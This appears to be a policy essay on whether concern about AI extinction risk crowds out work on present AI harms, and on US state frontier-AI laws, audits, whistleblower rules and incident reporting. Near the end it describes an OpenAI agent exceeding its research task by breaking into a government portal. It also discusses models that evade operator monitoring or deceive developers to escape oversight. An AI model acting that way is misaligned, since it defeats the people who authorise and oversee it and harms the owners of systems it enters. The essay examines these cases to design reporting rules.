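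Unlike the second study, the third had no British participants and asked everyone to rate every statement, rather than one randomly chosen statement of each kind. The two estimates differ by more than chance would usually produce. The headlines may have had a different effect in Britain, or the negative result may have been a fluke, since flukes become likely when researchers test dozens of hypotheses. Either way, the experiments do not consistently support the distraction claim, and Hoes and Gilardi state their conclusion with similar caution.

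### What headlines can't show about institutions

Participants could give the highest rating to bias, job loss and extinction alike, but legislative committees and foundations have to choose between problems because their time and money are limited. A senator who reads about extinction might stay just as worried about biased hiring and still use the committee's next hearing for frontier models. Participants also answered after a single exposure, so the experiments can't show what years of coverage do. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

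The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also treats the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but leaves open what they imply for institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

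Outside the laboratory, readers are also unlikely to see five extinction headlines in a row. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares news coverage with a large collection of academic papers on AI risk. News coverage gave more weight than the papers did to tangible effects on society, including misinformation, misuse, and economic and environmental harm. Misinformation, for instance, ranked seventh among the risks in the papers but was more prominent in the news.

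The argument that one agenda distracts institutions from the other rests mostly on proposed mechanisms and on the order of events. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), for example, argues that policymakers who assume someone will build AGI stop treating it as something they could promote or prevent, and that this assumption constrains their other choices. It also argues that a focus on extinction can look neutral, because almost nobody wants humanity to end, even though it directs attention towards imagined catastrophes.

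Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, notes that official American and European documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning that AI executives had signed, then praised the voluntary rules that companies had drawn up in the United States. According to Kayser-Bril, she later pushed to weaken much of the European Union's AI Act. These events are consistent with the charge that executives used future dangers to draw attention away from present ones. But other explanations, such as lobbying over costs or fear of falling behind the United States, also fit, and Kayser-Bril gives no evidence to distinguish between them.

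### Attention and grants after the extinction statement

The year 2023 offers a rough test of these claims, because coverage of existential risk rose suddenly that spring with the pause letter, Hinton's warnings and the extinction statement. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as dangerous models, which would not be expected if existential risk was taking over the policy agenda. That month Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, warned that ranking hypothetical existential harms above existing ones would shift resources and legislators' attention, but she called the order "quite comprehensive, which is great to see". Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights, election interference and privacy technology, although introducing a bill takes much less political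 time than passing one.

Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, once made the distraction argument. In 2025 he wrote that he had been wrong about both individual opinion and coalitions. In his view, the ethics and safety camps had often benefited from each other since the 2023 order, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

Google searches give some further, weaker evidence. Simply comparing the months before and after the wave of coverage would be misleading, because the release of GPT-4 made people search for everything to do with AI. A simple causal model of search data from January 2022 onwards tries to allow for this. It assumes that general interest in AI drives searches both for existential risk and for fourteen topics, people and organisations connected with present harms, and then estimates what effect existential risk has on top of that. Ten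 of the fourteen estimates can't be distinguished from zero. The other four, in standard deviations for each one-standard-deviation rise in searches about existential risk, are:

| Search | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 |

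Both negative effects are on searches for subjects, while the positive ones are on searches for an organisation and a person known for criticising AI. The 2023 quarrel may have led people to look up the critics without making them more curious about the problems. Searches for copyright still rose by 1.3 standard deviations after the coverage began, and searches for AI ethics rose by 1.0. But the model relies on the assumption that nothing else affected both kinds of search, which is almost certainly false. A lawsuit by an author, for example, could have prompted searches about copyright at any time. Twitter follower counts point in a similar direction. Prominent critics gained followers at least as fast during and after the wave of coverage as before it, and Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, saw sudden jumps.

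The funding data cover fewer organisations but are easier to interpret. The Ford and MacArthur foundations are major funders of groups working on present harms. The table shows three cases in which one of them made comparable grants before and after existential risk became prominent, with each total divided by the grant's length.

| Funder and recipient | 2021 grant | Per year | 2023 grant | Per year |
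|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford to the Algorithmic Justice League | $0.57m over 5 years | $0.11m | $1.33m over 3 years | $0.44m |
| Ford to DAIR | $1.00m over 3 years | $0.33m | $1.10m over 2 years | $0.55m |
| MacArthur to AI for the People | $0.20m over 2 years | $0.10m | $0.35m over 2 years | $0.18m |

All three rose, but MacArthur's two-year, $1 million grant to DAIR in 2021 had no visible successor by late 2023. That November, ten American philanthropies announced that they would give more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying over what period. Grants can take months to arrange, so funders may have decided on some of the 2023 awards before the spring. These figures make an immediate collapse in funding implausible, but they can't show whether the grants would have grown faster without the talk of extinction.

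Funding for work on present harms has also continued since then. In October 2025, another group of ten foundations, again including Ford and MacArthur, launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme to make AI serve people and communities. Much of this money comes from foundations with a long record of grants for social justice, whereas the large funders of long-term work tend to come from effective altruism. When the two agendas have separate donors with different aims, funding one rarely takes money from the other. The risk of crowding out is greater with donors who are new to AI and have a single budget for it, such as a technology billionaire or a government research council.

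The evidence on staff is the thinnest. Roytburg and Miller found many authors working in both fields, which suggests that people can move between them, but doesn't show which way they move or what they would otherwise have done. The present-focused agenda loses nothing when a machine learning engineer leaves an advertising company to test dangerous models, but it may lose a career's worth of work when a law student chooses frontier regulation over civil rights. To find out which case is typical, researchers would have to follow people's careers and ask about the jobs they turned down.

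Environmental politics is weak evidence that the two agendas can coexist, though it is sometimes offered as a reassuring comparison. Few people complain that climate change distracts from litter or habitat loss, but few environmentalists care about present damage and dismiss the long-term danger, so few would have reason to complain. Air pollution is a better test. It contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide and, like climate change, comes largely from emissions. Its share of deaths has fallen over the past three decades in high- and middle-income countries, though not in low-income ones, which shows that a society can make progress on an old problem while a newer one gains prominence. However, rich countries generally got their air pollution under control before they turned to the climate, and progress might have been faster with the public's full attention.

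### Summit agendas from Bletchley to New Delhi

The clearest sign of competition comes from the international AI summits, where the number of sessions is limited. At Britain's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the other had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. The organisers said that they did not mean to minimise bias, misinformation or job losses, but thought that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with them. This reasoning has some merit, because a dangerous model can threaten people in every country, whereas a government can regulate hiring software within its own borders. Still, ministers had at most a quarter of the discussion of risk in which to consider discrimination in detail.

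The balance then shifted away from safety. The Seoul summit of May 2024 kept safety as a theme but added innovation and inclusivity. France renamed its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and organised it around five themes, including AI in the public interest and the future of work. India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, took "people, planet and progress" as its motto. Only one of its seven themes was safe and trusted AI, and the others included skills, social inclusion and access to computing power.

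Long-term risk took space from present harms at Bletchley, and by New Delhi it had lost most of that space. This is evidence of crowding out, but it contradicts the claim in Noema that crowding out runs in only one direction. Some of the space went to neither agenda, as host governments increasingly used the summits to attract investment and promote their own industries. A summit programme also has limited influence. Bletchley did not stop any country from passing a law on discrimination, and New Delhi did not repeal any rules on frontier models.

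### What California's legislature passed

Legislation is a more consequential test than summit programmes, and California's lawmakers passed laws for both agendas in a single session. In 2025 they adopted what IAPP's *California 2025 legislative wrap-up* describes as the country's first frontier AI law and its first law on companion chatbots. The frontier law, SB 53, requires the developers of the largest models to publish safety protocols and report critical safety incidents. *California Tech Legislation Roundup* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025) lists it among 17 measures or pairs of measures on technology that Governor Gavin Newsom signed that year. The others covered present-day matters such as deepfake pornography, price-setting algorithms and the use of AI to write police reports.

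The following year, Newsom signed 22 of the 25 bills that National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws* counts as major. Twenty of the 22 concern privacy or present uses of AI. The other two set up a system for independent AI audits, which can serve both agendas. The table lists the main AI bills from the two years.

| Year | Mainly long-term, signed | Useful to both, signed | Mainly present harms, signed | Mainly present harms, vetoed |
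|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | SB 53 (frontier models) | AB 316 (no blaming harm on an AI's autonomy) | SB 243 (companion chatbots), AB 489 (chatbots posing as health professionals), AB 621 (deepfake pornography), SB 524 (police reports) | SB 7 (automated decisions at work), AB 1064 (children's chatbots), SB 11 (deepfake warnings) |
| 2026 | None | SB 813 and AB 1405 (audits) | SB 1119 (children's chatbots), SB 867 (toys with chatbots), SB 947 (automated discipline and dismissal), AB 1979 (AI in clinical care), SB 503 (bias in clinical software) | SB 903 (AI in psychotherapy), AB 2575 (clinical decision software) |

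Newsom's 2025 veto of a bill that would have protected workers from automated decisions is weak evidence of crowding out, even though he signed the frontier bill, SB 53, the same year, because he had other reasons for the veto. He called the worker bill's notice requirements "unfocused" and its restrictions too broad, and he thought lawmakers should first see how the state's new privacy regulations worked. A year later he signed SB 947, which bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. Frontier regulation had gone through a similar cycle. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and its sponsor returned with SB 53, which left out several of the testing and safety requirements.

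Industry pressure explains this pattern better than competition between the agendas. LAist reported that technology companies fought back hard in 2025, and that many of the resulting laws, including the one on frontier models, were weaker than their sponsors had intended. According to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, Newsom objected to the three bills he vetoed in 2026 because of broad wording and doubts about their feasibility. None of these explanations involves work on frontier models leaving too little time for other bills.

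In the only visible case of one bill displacing another, both bills concerned child safety, which belongs to the present-focused agenda. Tech Policy Press' *What tech bills California Governor Newsom signed or vetoed in 2025* recounts that legislators weakened SB 243, a chatbot bill, during the session. Two child safety groups, Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction, then withdrew their support and backed the stricter AB 1064. Newsom signed SB 243 and called it a better approach when he vetoed AB 1064.

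The 2026 list could suggest that present-focused work crowds out long-term governance, since it contains no law solely about frontier risk. On 10 September alone, Newsom signed more than ten bills on children's online safety, according to the L.A. Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). But SB 53 had only taken effect that January, so lawmakers may have seen less need for another frontier law. The audit laws also advanced part of the long-term agenda. In CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, the sponsors of these laws justify them with general worries about increasingly powerful systems and about companies that grade "their own homework".

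Counting signed and vetoed bills has a serious weakness, however. It misses bills that are crowded out earlier, when a legislator decides which bill to write or a committee chair declines to schedule a hearing, and nobody has to publish reasons for those decisions. It also weights all bills equally, though one frontier bill that takes two years to negotiate may use more political time than five uncontroversial bills on deepfakes.

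The first problem is somewhat smaller in figures for other states, which include bills that never passed. In Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025), 2.9% of that year's state AI bills are on frontier or foundation models, and another 5.4% are on "AI safety". Together they are fewer than the bills on employment (9.6%) or on automated and high-risk decisions (11.7%). The enacted laws also cover a mix of topics. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* counts 27 state laws relevant to private AI companies between 2023 and 2025, including frontier laws in California and New York and others on transparency for generative AI.

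State committees set up to study AI have paid even less attention to long-term risk. *Regulating AI* (2026) compares their reports with research papers in human-computer interaction and related fields. Misinformation came up in 44% of the reports and 46% of the papers. But 48% of the papers discussed AI that pursues its own goals or conflicts with human ones, and none of the reports did. The comparison measures only how often a subject comes up, which is a rough guide to how seriously legislators take it. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of rogue AI has taken over state politics.

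### Whether concrete harms help the long-term agenda or replace it

If the public cares more easily about present harms, long-term campaigners have to decide whether to talk about those instead. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 campaign messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

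Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last. According to the paper's abstract, extinction did worst "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was worst or second-worst for most groups, and people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six themes. Three messages per theme is also a small sample of what a campaign could say, and a single message about an AI therapist making someone doubt what was real pulled down the average for mental health.

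These results don't contradict those of Hoes and Gilardi, whose participants could worry about everything at once. Trippenbach and colleagues made respondents choose, so some theme had to come last even if every message moved people. This is closer to the choice a campaign faces when it can buy only one advertisement, but it gives little evidence of how many people would act. The focus groups are another reason for caution, because people cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected their own job with politics, and often thought retraining was up to them.

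Trippenbach and colleagues hope that worry about concrete harms will spread to catastrophic ones. They note that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, then rose in August 2025 after news coverage of the suicide of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had confided in ChatGPT. Such a scandal could lead legislators to require independent audits and safety tests before release, impose liability and protect whistleblowers. Like Baum, they think regulators could later apply the same powers to more dangerous systems. Different grievances can also merge into one cause, as worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy did in the environmental movement.

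They warn that this could fail if legislators stop at symbolic bans or age limits for chatbots, which would calm the public without giving regulators any lasting ability to supervise developers. It could also fail if the industry dismisses the whole subject as a moral panic.

California's 2026 session had examples of both outcomes. SB 1119, which legislators named Adam's Law, requires chatbot operators to assess risks and undergo independent child-safety audits. This gives auditors experience with AI companies, though on a narrow subject. The ban on toys with companion chatbots and the limits on addictive feeds for users under 16 protect children but do little to help supervise frontier developers. The state's general audit laws come closest to the spillover that advocates hoped for, but there is no evidence so far that the campaign for children's safety produced them, and California had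 passed SB 53 a year earlier.

Trippenbach and colleagues are not neutral. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, and another author works for the campaign agency Blue State. The fourth is at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that presents the study on its own site as *AI risk communication for public mobilization*. Trippenbach and colleagues say they were among the people moved to act by early warnings of mortal danger, so they had no obvious wish to find that extinction messages do poorly. They do have an interest in concluding that better messages will lead to better policy, which they haven't tested.

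A group worried about extinction could crowd out long-term work if it spends half its budget on advertisements about children and chatbots, because that money and staff would otherwise have gone to the long-term agenda. The agenda may gain more than it loses if the campaign leads to general powers to test and audit AI. If the campaign leads only to age checks, long-term work will have lost half the group's budget to a children's campaign that benefited from the group's support.

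## Governance tasks that serve both agendas

Both agendas would benefit from general powers to test and audit AI, disclosure rules, whistleblower protection, liability, incident reporting and expert staff in government. Bristow and colleagues observe that people on both sides support many of the same policy proposals and want companies to assess a system's likely effects in advance. But people who agree that an audit is needed may want the auditor to examine different systems, look for different faults and report to different people.

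### What the frontier laws cover

Three American states have laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law in March 2026. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 in July. Both laws take effect in January 2027, though developers have until 2028 to meet the Illinois law's main duties.

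Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the three laws, finds their thresholds practically identical. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the heaviest duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The laws also share a definition of catastrophic risk. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), it means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do at least one of the following:

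- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Most of the present-focused agenda falls outside this definition. A biased hiring program could reject 100,000 qualified people without injuring any of them. A chatbot that encouraged 60 teenagers to hurt themselves over a year would have more than 50 victims, but the harm would come from many separate conversations rather than a single incident.

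The definition also leaves out part of the long-term agenda. It doesn't cover Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe, in which many limited harms gradually weaken a society. Of the three problems that don't fall entirely within either agenda, it covers an AI-assisted biological attack but not mass job loss or the concentration of power.

Legislators acknowledged the limits of these laws in the findings of both SB 53 and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, writing that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

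### Testing models and checking the tests

An evaluator tests a model by giving it tasks, scoring the results and inferring how it will behave in use. The inference is the hard part, because a good score on a written medical exam may be weak evidence of how a model advises a frightened patient.

Ethics and safety researchers both worry about what evaluations can establish. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model sort the contents of the 163 papers outside the disengaged group, and this was the most common theme, appearing in 75% of the ethics papers and 76% of the safety papers. Nobody independently checked the model's sorting, and these 163 papers are unusual, so the figures don't describe either field as a whole. Still, the two fields study some of the same faults, such as test questions that leak into a model's training data and scores that measure the wrong thing. One of the ethics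 papers states that "many benchmarks do not have a clear definition of what they claim to measure".

Researchers from the two agendas seldom work together on the faults in evaluations. Safety-oriented evaluation came up in 67% of the compartmentalized coexistence papers but only 49% of the critical bridging papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh therefore see a joint account of what evaluations can and cannot establish as the largest opportunity for bridging.

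A joint account would still have to allow for different tests. Checking for discrimination requires the finished product, realistic users and a comparison between groups, while people checking for dangerous abilities often want the model before release and with its safeguards switched off, to find out the worst it can do.

Rare dangerous actions are also harder to measure than hiring bias. Suppose a hiring program wrongly rejects 5% of qualified men and 8% of qualified women. A test with 2,000 qualified applicants of each sex would almost always reveal the gap. If an evaluator runs an AI agent 3,000 times and it never does anything dangerous, the evaluator can be about 95% confident that the true rate of dangerous actions is below one in 1,000 runs. If customers run the agent a million times a day, that still allows for up to 1,000 dangerous actions daily. The calculation also assumes that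 the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use.

None of the three state laws prescribes a particular test. California's law requires a large frontier developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities and what it does about them. The company sets its own thresholds, and the state can penalise it for breaking its own framework, so a cautious company has a reason to promise very little.

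Biometric Update's *Pressure grows for AI regulation focused on children's safety* reports that more than 100 organisations have asked governments to make companies show that systems affecting children are safe before selling them. Long-term campaigners have wanted the same kind of rule for powerful models since the pause letter of 2023. A shared law could require each developer to state its claims about a system, name the test that supports each claim and let an outsider repeat the test. Present-focused and long-term campaigners would then each specify the claims they care about, such as equal error rates or an inability to help build a weapon.

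### Independent audit

California's vetoed frontier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual third-party audits and incident reports within 72 hours. The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 left out both requirements. Illinois has since adopted both, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large frontier developer to hire an auditor every year from January 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a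 redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

The audit covers compliance with one section of the Act, which deals mainly with the company's framework and disclosures. An auditor would report a company that skipped a weapons test it had promised to run. But the auditor doesn't have to judge whether the test was good, and a company with a lax framework could pass by following it. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the auditor checks it only indirectly, through the framework's description of how the company responds to incidents.

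This kind of audit gives an outsider access to a developer's internal records, which the long-term agenda badly needs. The present-focused agenda needs auditors to examine what a product does to people, for example by comparing decisions about similar applicants, and to publish results that a rejected applicant can use. The chatbot audits in California's SB 1119 partly meet that need for children.

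Under California's general audit laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, whether an audit finds discrimination or a dangerous capability will depend on the standard the auditor applies. People from both agendas therefore have a reason to help write those standards, which will probably attract much less public attention than the bills did.

Both agendas also need more auditors. Latham & Watkins expect few candidates to qualify in Illinois at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. They suggest that firms with a background in cybersecurity or algorithmic auditing could learn the work. If so, a firm that began by checking hiring software for bias might later audit a frontier developer. This would be an example of Baum's argument that rules about present problems build expertise for later ones.

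### Disclosure and documentation

Both agendas already use model cards, which describe a model's intended uses and limits. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list model cards among the methods developed in AI ethics, along with datasheets, which describe where a dataset came from and what it contains. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, both critics of the long-term agenda, led much of that work. Under SB 53, a frontier developer can publish the information the state requires in a model card.

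The disclosures required by California's law reflect its focus on catastrophe. When a frontier developer releases a model, it must publish the model's intended uses, any restrictions on use, the languages it supports and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. The law does not require them to publish error rates for different groups or the results of tests involving children.

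A separate California law, AB 2013, requires companies to disclose details about their training data. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics researchers study the origin of data to detect copyrighted, illegal or abusive material, while safety researchers want to know what a model has memorised and how well it generalises. If the disclosures are detailed enough, an illustrator could check whether a company trained on her work, and a safety researcher could check whether the training data included the questions used to test the model.

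The agendas differ more over who should see the results. A person who suspects discrimination can't use a report that only officials can read, but publishing exactly how a model got around its safeguards could help other people repeat it. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Developers can also redact public documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. A shared rule could take the same approach to bias tests by making the results public and keeping technical details confidential.

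### Whistleblower protection

Employees may know about problems that a company's published documents leave out. SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a danger, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates on each investigation. If an employee sues and shows that reporting probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The court can award legal fees to an employee who wins.

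But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and only reports about catastrophic danger or violations of the Act. An employee who tests models for weapons risks qualifies, but a content moderator who sees a chatbot giving a child advice on self-harm probably doesn't, especially if the moderator works for a contractor. The California Legislature left the state's general whistleblower law in place, so an engineer who reports illegal discrimination is still protected, though someone who reports a harmful but lawful chatbot may not be.

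Whistleblower protection may be the easiest task for the two agendas to share, since their supporters don't have to agree on a test or a threshold for catastrophe. A worker needs only a reasonable belief that something is seriously wrong and a safe place to report it. Both agendas would benefit if whistleblower law covered all workers, including contractors, and all serious dangers to health, safety or civil rights.

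### Liability

Liability makes a company pay for the damage it causes, which compensates victims and gives the company a reason to be careful. The three frontier laws instead impose civil penalties for violations such as failing to publish a framework or report an incident, and only the state's attorney general can seek them. The Illinois law expressly gives private individuals no right to sue over violations, and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* reports that New York's law gives them no such right either.

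California caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, and New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. For a company with revenue just above $500 million, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, and it is a far smaller share for the largest developers. California's penalties apply only to large frontier developers, although smaller ones have some of the same duties.

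If an AI system wrongly refuses someone a job or benefit, that person needs the right to sue, access to the company's records and probably a lawyer who doesn't charge upfront. Lawsuits would do little about extinction, so the long-term agenda needs penalties for taking the risk, even if nothing goes wrong.

The two forms of liability can support each other. SB 53 and the Illinois law leave duties under other laws in place, so victims can still sue on other grounds. Their lawyers could use a company's published framework or audit report as evidence that the company knew about a danger. California's AB 316, which stops defendants from blaming harm on an AI system's autonomy, helps plaintiffs both in ordinary injury cases and in cases where an agent has escaped its operator's control.

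### Expertise inside government

Officials can't judge a company's test results unless some of them understand the tests. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services that will enforce the RAISE Act, make rules and publish a yearly report. Fees from developers will pay for the office. Illinois also charges large developers for the cost of administering its law, but gives the work to its emergency management agency. California sends incident reports to its Office of Emergency Services and each year asks its Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions.

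An emergency agency is a reasonable choice for handling catastrophes, since it already coordinates disaster response. It is a less obvious choice for handling complaints about biased software, which require people who know civil rights law and the sector using the software. Engineers who can run and examine models would be useful for both.

SB 53 also has a provision that people working on present-focused social good might welcome. It creates a 14-member group to plan CalCompute, a public cloud computing service meant to widen access to computing power. Three members come from labour organisations and three from groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates. The provision takes effect only if the state funds it.

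Research on public oversight is less evenly split between the two fields than research on evaluation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 13 of the 38 bridging papers from AI safety (34%) discussed the knowledge and authority that public oversight needs, compared with only one of the 21 from AI ethics (5%). Oversight was a more common topic in the ethics papers that confronted AI safety, where seven of the 26 discussed it (27%). Ethics researchers seem to discuss oversight more often when they criticise AI safety than when they try to work with it.

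The numbers are also small. A gap like the one between 13 of 38 and one of 21 would arise by chance about once in 90 comparisons. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared fifteen themes, so the chance that at least one would show such a gap is roughly one in six. Still, the finding points to a need for more joint work on auditing and incident reporting. Safety papers in the sample raise practical questions about both, including how to "establish and enforce audit reporting standards independent of the firms being audited". Ethics researchers have long studied audits and accountability, and could help answer these questions.

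### What each law would catch

The table shows what the laws would do about a discriminatory system, a chatbot that harms a child, and a catastrophe. The last two rows cover California laws on present harms, for comparison.

| Law | Discriminatory system | Chatbot that harms a child | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | No | Not in ordinary cases | Yes: published framework and incident reports |
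| RAISE Act (New York) | No | Not in ordinary cases | Yes: similar duties, with a dedicated office |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | No | Not in ordinary cases | Yes: similar duties, with annual audits from 2028 |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California) | If the audit standard includes it | If the audit standard includes it | If the audit standard includes it |
| SB 503 (California) | Yes, in clinical software | No | No |
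| SB 1119 (California) | No | Yes: risk assessments and audits | No |

One possible exception is the requirement in SB 53 and the Illinois law that developers report a loss of control over a frontier model that causes even one death or bodily injury. Neither law defines "loss of control", so a lawyer could argue that a chatbot that talked a child into self-harm was out of control. But the argument would probably fail, because such a chatbot may be working much as its developer designed it.

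A "yes" in the last column means that the law requires a developer to describe its precautions and tell the government about certain failures. This gives officials a chance to act earlier, but it may not prevent a catastrophe.

### An incident report for both agendas

Incident reporting lets officials and other companies learn from a failure before it happens again. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* traces California's system to an expert group that Governor Newsom convened, which recommended incident reporting, transparency and whistleblower protection.

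California gives frontier developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the limit is 24 hours. The report only has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists the same four items for New York. These items don't include how many people the incident affected, who they were or whether anyone has told them.

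Members of the public can also report incidents. In California, however, the Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public. This works for failures inside a laboratory, which the public rarely sees, but poorly for wrongful decisions, because the victims are often the first to notice them.

California also exempts incident reports from public records requests. According to CalMatters (2025), state legislators and the governor will receive the reports instead, though details that companies call trade secrets may be removed. From 2027, the office will also send legislators and the governor an annual summary that doesn't identify companies.

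SB 53's reporting threshold fails the long-term agenda in one respect. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm. If a thief copies a frontier model's weights, the trained numbers needed to run it, the company has to report the theft only if it leads to death or injury. By then, the thief may have made many more copies. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, which the company must report even if nobody is hurt.

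A report that serves both agendas needs two separate triggers. The numbers below are illustrative, and legislators would have to adjust them after seeing how many reports arrive.

- Harm trigger: an AI system contributes to a death or serious injury, or a single fault causes wrong decisions about income, work, housing, credit, education or medical care for at least 50 people.
- Control trigger: an AI system enters another organisation's computers without permission, or evades its operator's monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour. Nobody has to be hurt.

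The organisation that runs the system would have to report incidents, whatever the model's size, and so would the developer if it knew of them. Reports of control incidents would be due within 72 hours, because the same model may be running elsewhere and engineers may lose the logs. Reports of harm incidents would be due within 15 days. A count of the people affected and a comparison between groups would follow within another 60 days, since discrimination takes time to measure. The deadline for either report would be 24 hours if someone was in immediate danger or the agent was still out of control.

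One office would receive every report, forwarding harm reports to the civil rights agency and the sector regulator, and control reports to the officials who supervise frontier developers. The organisation would tell the people affected how to appeal, and would warn the owner of any computer system that an agent had entered. The office would publish a summary within 90 days, leaving out personal details and any instructions that would help someone repeat an attack.

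The first incident in the table below is invented. In it, a state benefits agency uses a program that can stop payments on its own. After an update, the program treats missing payslips as undeclared income. The second incident is Australia's Medicare case, treated as if OpenAI had to file this report in California.

| Field | Wrongful denial of benefits | Agent outside its permissions |
|---|---|---|
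| Operator and system | State benefits agency; a supplier's eligibility program | OpenAI; an internal agent without the usual safeguards |
| Dates | Fault began 1 March; agency found it 20 March | Breach on 19 June; security team had documented it by 12 August |
| Authorised task | Stop payments to people with undeclared income | Research medical spending |
| What happened | Program stopped payments to 1,400 eligible people | Agent broke into a government statistics portal and took non-public files |
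| People affected | Average loss of $900 a month; people with foreign-language documents three times as likely to lose payments | No sign of access to personal records, according to OpenAI |
| Did it exceed its permissions? | No | Yes |
| Trigger and deadline | Harm; 4 April | Control; 15 August at the latest |
| Who hears first | Civil rights agency, benefits regulator and claimants | Frontier regulator and the Australian agency that owns the portal |
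| Remedy | Restore and repay benefits; correct the program | Restrict the agent; repair the portal |

SB 53 would not require anyone to report the benefits case. The agency is not a frontier developer, and the program is probably far too small to be a frontier model. The claimants lose $1.26 million a month, so their losses would take about 66 years to reach $1 billion. Even then, the program would not have done any of the three things the definition of catastrophic risk requires.

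On the facts reported so far, SB 53 wouldn't have required a report of the Medicare case either. Nobody has reported a death, an injury or an attempt by the agent to deceive OpenAI. With the control trigger, the Australian government would have heard by 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI notified it.

A single lower threshold for everything may seem simpler. The next table shows whether each of five possible thresholds would require a report.

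| Single threshold | Benefits case | Agent case |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage | No | No |
| Any death or bodily injury | No, unless someone falls ill and can prove the cause | No |
| Wrong decisions about at least 50 people | Yes | No |
| Any action outside the system's permissions | No | Yes |
| Any error by any AI system | Yes | Yes |

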